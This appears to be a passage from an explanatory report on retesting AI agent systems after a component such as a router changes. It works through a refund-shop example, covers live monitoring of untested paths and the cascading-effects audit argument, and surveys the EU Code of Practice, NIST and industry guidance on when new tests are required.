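A chain that fails one time in ten after a part changes could easily pass a single test run, so testers should run a chain more than once if its failure could have the worst outcomes.

If a team tests on the same sample after every update, a change in score can't come from different tasks. But the team may start tuning its prompts to those tasks, so it should add some new ones for each release. It should also run the old and new versions side by side where it can, because a hosted model may have changed since the last test.

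Comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a slow decline. If ten updates in a row each lower the success rate by one point, no single comparison looks alarming, but the system has lost ten points. Testers can catch this by also comparing each version with the last one that had a full evaluation.

### A router update that leaves everything else the same

Suppose the shop installs router 3.2 to save money. The models, adapter, tools and harness stay the same, so the results from testing each part separately still hold for them. A team that retested only the components that changed would test the router alone, perhaps on single questions, and might find it cheaper and just as accurate.

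The shop has saved the 1,000 prefixes from just before the refund step. It runs the new router on them, which needs no calls to the models that do the work. The new router picks the small model 300 times, while the old one picked it 20 times. With the old error rates, the expected share of wrong refunds changes as follows:

Router 3.1: 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.4% ≈ 0.6%

Router 3.2: 0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 0.4% ≈ 3.3%

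At 10,000 requests a day, that would raise wrong refunds from about 60 to about 330 a day. The 4% limit in the statement also worked as intended, because the old finding stops applying before the new router reaches any customers.

Even 3.3% may be too low. The old router may have given the small model only simple requests, in which case the 280 prefixes that the new router has moved to it are probably harder. The shop therefore forces the small model to continue from each of those 280 prefixes in a sandbox, and it sends 56 wrong refunds, or 20%. The estimate rises to

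0.02 × 10% + 0.28 × 20% + 0.70 × 0.4% ≈ 6.1%

These saved prefixes all come from runs with the old router. The new one may also route the customer search differently, which would change the model's input before the refund, so the shop still needs complete runs with the new router. It might keep router 3.2 for searches, add a rule that only the large model can send refunds, and rerun the refund chains to check that the rule works.

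### Watching live use for untested paths

Tests before release can't include every path users will trigger. The harness can record the path of each live run and compare it with the tested paths. An alert is useful when an untested path appears, or when a known path becomes much more common than it was in the test.

A simple statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, predicts how often new paths will appear. If n₁ paths occurred exactly once in n runs, then

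chance that the next run takes a new path ≈ n₁ / n

If 30 paths occurred only once in the shop's 1,000 free runs, about 3% of live runs would take a path that the test never produced. At 10,000 requests a day, that is about 300 runs a day. The estimate works only if live requests resemble the test requests. It also depends on how finely the shop defines a path, because counting every difference in wording as a separate path would make almost every run new.

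The response can depend on what the new path is about to do. A new order of searches may only need to be logged for someone to review. If the next step would send money, the harness can hold the payment until a person approves it. Testers can then reproduce the path in a sandbox, run it enough times to estimate its risk and add it to the test set.

A familiar path can still fail for a new reason, such as the missing unit in the revenue example, so testers also need to check a random sample of ordinary runs for wrong outcomes. NIST is in the early stages of researching automated "probes" that would build traceability into agent systems.

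### Why nobody may see the whole path

The shop can watch its own router and tools, but it rents its models from another company. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that this kind of divided control leaves a gap in current audits. They use "cascade" for the way effects build up as each component's output affects the next, and want auditors to study the cascade as well as models and finished applications.

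Their example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the combined text as a crisis, which triggers an intervention plan, and a language model writes a response based on that plan. The system has turned a remark about momentary stress into a formal report. Each component could have done roughly what its designers intended, so testing them separately might not reveal the problem.

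Neumann and Singh give three reasons why such effects are hard to audit. Components may not separate cleanly, because they can form loops, call one another repeatedly or become active only under certain conditions. Each party sees only part of the system. An agent can also assemble the chain at run time, for instance by finding and choosing an online service that nobody had listed beforehand.

Control and visibility are usually split along these lines:

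| Party | What it controls | What it may be unable to see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's weights, safety training and updates | The developer's tools, and what happens after the model replies |
| Application developer | The application's instructions, router, tools and databases | The provider's training data, hidden instructions and unannounced updates |
| User | The request, uploaded files and stored preferences | Most of what happens between the request and the answer |

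An outside service, such as the one that identifies crisis messages, adds another party that sees only part of the system. Releasing a model's weights solves only part of the problem. Neumann and Singh point out that auditors could then examine the model but might still know nothing about the software around it.

Neumann and Singh answer the objection that nobody needs to see inside the chain because testing the finished application will catch any bad outcome that matters. On that view, if the shop tests the whole assistant with router 3.2, it will find the extra wrong refunds without knowing what the model provider did. Neumann and Singh accept that such a test can detect the outcome, but they argue that it doesn't explain how the outcome came about, so it can't show who should fix it or who is responsible for putting things right. It may also miss behaviour that appears only under conditions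 the testers didn't foresee.

The reply is strong when the question is whether to release a particular version, because a shop that finds too many wrong refunds can delay the release before it knows the cause. It is weaker when the system needs a repair or when parts keep changing. The shop couldn't tell from the 6.1% error rate alone whether to replace the router, the small model or a tool, but a record of which model sent each refund would point to the routing.

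Neumann and Singh offer an argument and illustrations, not experiments, so they don't show how often cascades cause harm that existing audits miss. They also claim that unintended failures become "inevitable" when components interact in ways no single party can observe. That seems too strong, since a system with a few parts and strict limits on what they pass to one another might never fail this way. Testers can measure whether a given system's parts behave independently by comparing results from testing them in isolation and in combination.

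Neumann and Singh note, however, that publishing safety instructions could help attackers write requests that get around them. The parties could instead share detailed records with an auditor and publish a shorter report.

### What the rules require after a change

The main binding duties come from the EU's AI Act, whose Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models. The European Commission applies this label to a small number of providers of the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting of the relevant code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The refund shop would not be one of them, although other parts of the Act might apply to its system.

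The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet the duties. Signing it is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can also show compliance by other means. According to the overview, the duties apply from 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026.

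The Code's safety chapter covers models, not AI systems, but providers that sign agree to consider the system architecture and other software around the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. They have to test the model with scaffolding and tools equivalent to those they expect in use. If they run products that contain their own model, they also have to monitor the model as part of those products. The definition of "model" includes versions with different tools or fine-tuned for different purposes, so it seems to cover many adapters.

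Signatories must also keep a description of how software components "build or feed into each other", but only as far as they are aware of it. A provider that doesn't know which tools its customers have connected can't describe that part of the path, so much of the visibility gap that Neumann and Singh describe remains under the Code.

Some of the Code's reporting duties match the list at the start of this section. Providers have to describe how they ran and scored each evaluation, how they elicited the model's abilities, and the foreseeable conditions under which their safety case would no longer hold. They also have to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are unlikely to show a rare chain. If a path occurs in 2% of runs, there is about a 10% chance that any of the five contains it. The Code separately requires providers to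 supply any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, so a provider that has found a dangerous rare path has to report it even if the random samples miss it.

Under the Code, changing a component can require new tests, but doesn't always. A provider must update its report and repeat the risk assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined its case that the systemic risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include access to additional tools, further training, more computing power at run time and material changes in how AI systems integrate the model. If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish this work before releasing the new version. It doesn't have to repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate, so it may be able to rerun only the affected chains.

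A router update isn't among the examples, although it could count as a change in integration. Even then, it would have to affect a systemic risk, such as help with large cyberattacks, so more mistaken refunds at one shop wouldn't qualify. Providers also have to update the report for their most capable models at least every six months. There are exceptions, including one for models whose abilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources haven't changed.

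In the United States, the relevant NIST documents are advisory. A NIST (2026) request for information defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives it tools, so it covers more than the model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026 on planning, running and reporting automated tests of language models and agent systems. In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced a draft four-stage method that organisations can adapt to their own systems, including agents. Neither announcement sets a rule for retesting after a component changes. CAISI and another NIST laboratory have also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST (2026) lists among its current work on agents.

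International guidance is less developed for agents than for models. NAAIMES (2026), an international network that works on AI evaluation, excludes agent evaluations from its July guidance. It notes that many of its practices still apply to them, but that scaffolding, sandbox settings and agent reliability raise further problems. It refers readers to other documents, including NIST's January draft.

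The Frontier Model Forum lists safety frameworks published by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and says they name dangerous capabilities in advance and use assessments to decide what safeguards a model needs. According to the Forum, a new ability such as computer use may need its own assessment even if the model scores lower than its predecessors on ordinary benchmarks. Experts then judge whether the ability removes an obstacle to serious harm. The Forum adds that basic computer use or a longer context might not call for more testing. Because this approach requires new tests only when risk changes meaningfully, a new tool or router doesn't lead to them unless someone first recognises what it could make possible.
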